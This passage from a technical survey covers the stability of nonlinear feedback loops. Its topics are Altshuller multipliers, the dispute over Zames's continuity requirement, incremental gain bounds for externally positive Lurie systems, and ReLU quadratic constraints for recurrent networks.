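$$G(s)=\frac{g}{(s^2+0.1s+1)(s+100)}\qquad\text{with }g=909 .$$

With a saturation and the input $\sin 2t$, the loop can settle into either an oscillation that stays within the saturation limits or one that reaches them. With a deadzone, Heath and colleagues also found responses that take three periods of the input to repeat. The circle criterion covers this loop only up to $g=20.77$. Above $g=73.37$, no Altshuller multiplier exists for this input's period, π. At $g=50$, they found multipliers by hand for periods from π to 1.08π and proved that none exists for 0.99π.

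### The dispute over continuity

Multipliers don't guarantee the continuous input-output map that Zames required, so a stability proof that relies on them falls short of his standard. Heath and colleagues repeat Kulkarni and Safonov's observation that, ironically, the definition of stability in Zames's paper with Falb doesn't require continuity either.

The reply by Heath and Carrasco, that a finite gain is enough to limit the effect of noise, has a short proof. The output up to time $T$ depends only on the input up to time $T$, so a gain bound $h$ gives

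$$\frac1T\sum_{k\le T}|y_k|^2\ \le\ h^2\,\frac1T\sum_{k\le T}|u_k|^2 .$$

As $T$ grows, both sides become average power. For noise added to a constant input, $u$ and $y$ are deviations from the equilibrium and $h$ is the offset gain. In the saturation loop with $g=0.8$, noise of root-mean-square size 0.03 added to a constant $r$ therefore moves $v$ by at most 0.39 in the long run. This bound holds even though nobody has proved that the loop has finite incremental gain.

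At $g=1$, Zames's concern is justified. Heath and Carrasco switched the input between 0 and 2.7 every 200 steps and added noise with a variance of 0.001. The loop oscillated after the first two upward steps but not after the third. Both an equilibrium and a cycle are possible for the same input, and a little noise during the transient can determine which one the loop settles into.

The noise result doesn't cover periodic references. For a periodic reference, the circle criterion or an Altshuller multiplier for that period can exclude jumps between different responses. Heath and colleagues concede in their 2025 paper that the loss of continuity "might be considered an Achilles' heel" of the method.

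Even for inputs that become constant, the noise result concerns only long-run averages. Heath and Carrasco give the example of an input to the Fromion–Safonov loop that follows $\sin 2t$ for a long time and then stops changing, where a little noise can still alter the transient considerably. They don't know whether their result extends to references that change slowly. They also point out that both of their examples of sensitivity to small changes have a high gain, at least 28.58 for the saturation loop and at least 311 for the other. They know of no example with a low gain.

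### Loops with a positive linear part

For some loops, a much simpler argument gives a bound on the incremental gain without any multiplier. A linear system is externally positive if nonnegative inputs produce nonnegative outputs when it starts at rest. Drummond, Guiver and Turner (2025), in *A note on incremental stability of externally positive Lurie systems*, consider loops with such a linear part and a nonlinearity whose slopes lie in [−δ, δ]. For two trajectories from the same starting state, the absolute difference between their outputs satisfies

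$$|\Delta y|\ \le\ \delta\,g*|\Delta y|+g_e*|\Delta w| .$$

Here $g$ and $g_e$ are the responses of the linear part to a brief pulse from the nonlinearity and from the external input $w$, and the star adds up the effects of all earlier times. Both responses are nonnegative, so integrating over time replaces them by their total areas $G(0)$ and $G_e(0)$:

$$\int|\Delta y|\,dt\ \le\ \frac{G_e(0)}{1-\delta\,G(0)}\int|\Delta w|\,dt\qquad\text{if }\delta\,G(0)<1 .$$

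The nonlinearity enters only through its Lipschitz bound at each instant, which holds for any two trajectories.

The result also confirms Kalman's 1957 conjecture for loops with externally positive systems, because the gain δ is always the worst case for them. Kalman proposed that a loop with a slope-restricted nonlinearity is stable if it is stable with every linear gain in the slope interval. This is false in general, and the saturation loop at $g=1$ provides a counterexample. The loop is stable when any linear gain from 0 to 1 replaces the saturation. But if we measure all signals from the equilibrium for the input 2.7, we get a loop with no input and slopes in [0, 1] that can cycle forever.

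With several inputs and outputs, the condition becomes a bound on the eigenvalues of a small matrix. In an example with 34 states, Drummond and colleagues certified slopes up to 1.87 in 0.006 seconds. The circle criterion gave the same limit but took 43 minutes.

The test is conservative because it ignores the sign of the feedback. The linear part of the saturation loop is also externally positive, but the test must allow for slopes from −1 to 1, so it covers the loop only up to $g=1/5.84\approx0.17$. The circle criterion uses the fact that the slopes are nonnegative and covers it up to $g=0.65$.

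Piengeon and Guiver (2024), in *A linear dissipativity approach to incremental input-to-state stability*, prove a similar result for positive Lurye systems, whose states also stay nonnegative. Miller computes incremental gains for discrete-time loops of this kind by linear programming, which is easier than semidefinite programming. The difference between two nonnegative states can have either sign, so Miller measures it by a weighted sum of absolute values. Miller also uses the method to design controllers that limit the incremental gain. In a ten-state example whose linear part was unstable on its own, the linear program found a controller for nonlinearities with slopes up to about 0.31.

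### ReLU signals at different times

The products of nonnegative ReLU quantities from earlier sections also give constraints across time. *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* combines the outputs $z$ and excesses $z-v$ of a whole layer at one step with those at other steps. The weights on these products must be nonnegative, except on the product $z(z-v)$ for one neuron at one step, which is always zero. The multipliers for slope-restricted functions must also satisfy conditions on their row and column sums, so they form a subset of the ReLU class.

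The constraints hold up to every finite time, and comparing the signal with values further in its past never makes the optimal bound worse. For a recurrent network with two neurons, the bounds on the gain were as follows.

| Steps of memory | Slopes in [0, 1] | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.22 | 4.017 |
| 1 | 1.787 | 1.554 |
| 2 | 1.698 | 1.300 |
| 3 | 1.698 | 1.136 |

One step of memory reduces the bound for slope-restricted functions by a factor of eight.

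These bounds are on the gain from zero, and the ReLU constraints are even harder to move to another reference than the shift inequalities. Suppose changes are measured from an equilibrium at which a neuron receives 1. An input change of −1 at one step changes the output by −1, and an input change of 1 at another step changes it by 1. The product of the output changes is −1, but the constraint requires it to be nonnegative. A network with biases usually has such an equilibrium, so bounding its offset gain requires returning to the slope-restricted multipliers and comparing each neuron only with its own past.
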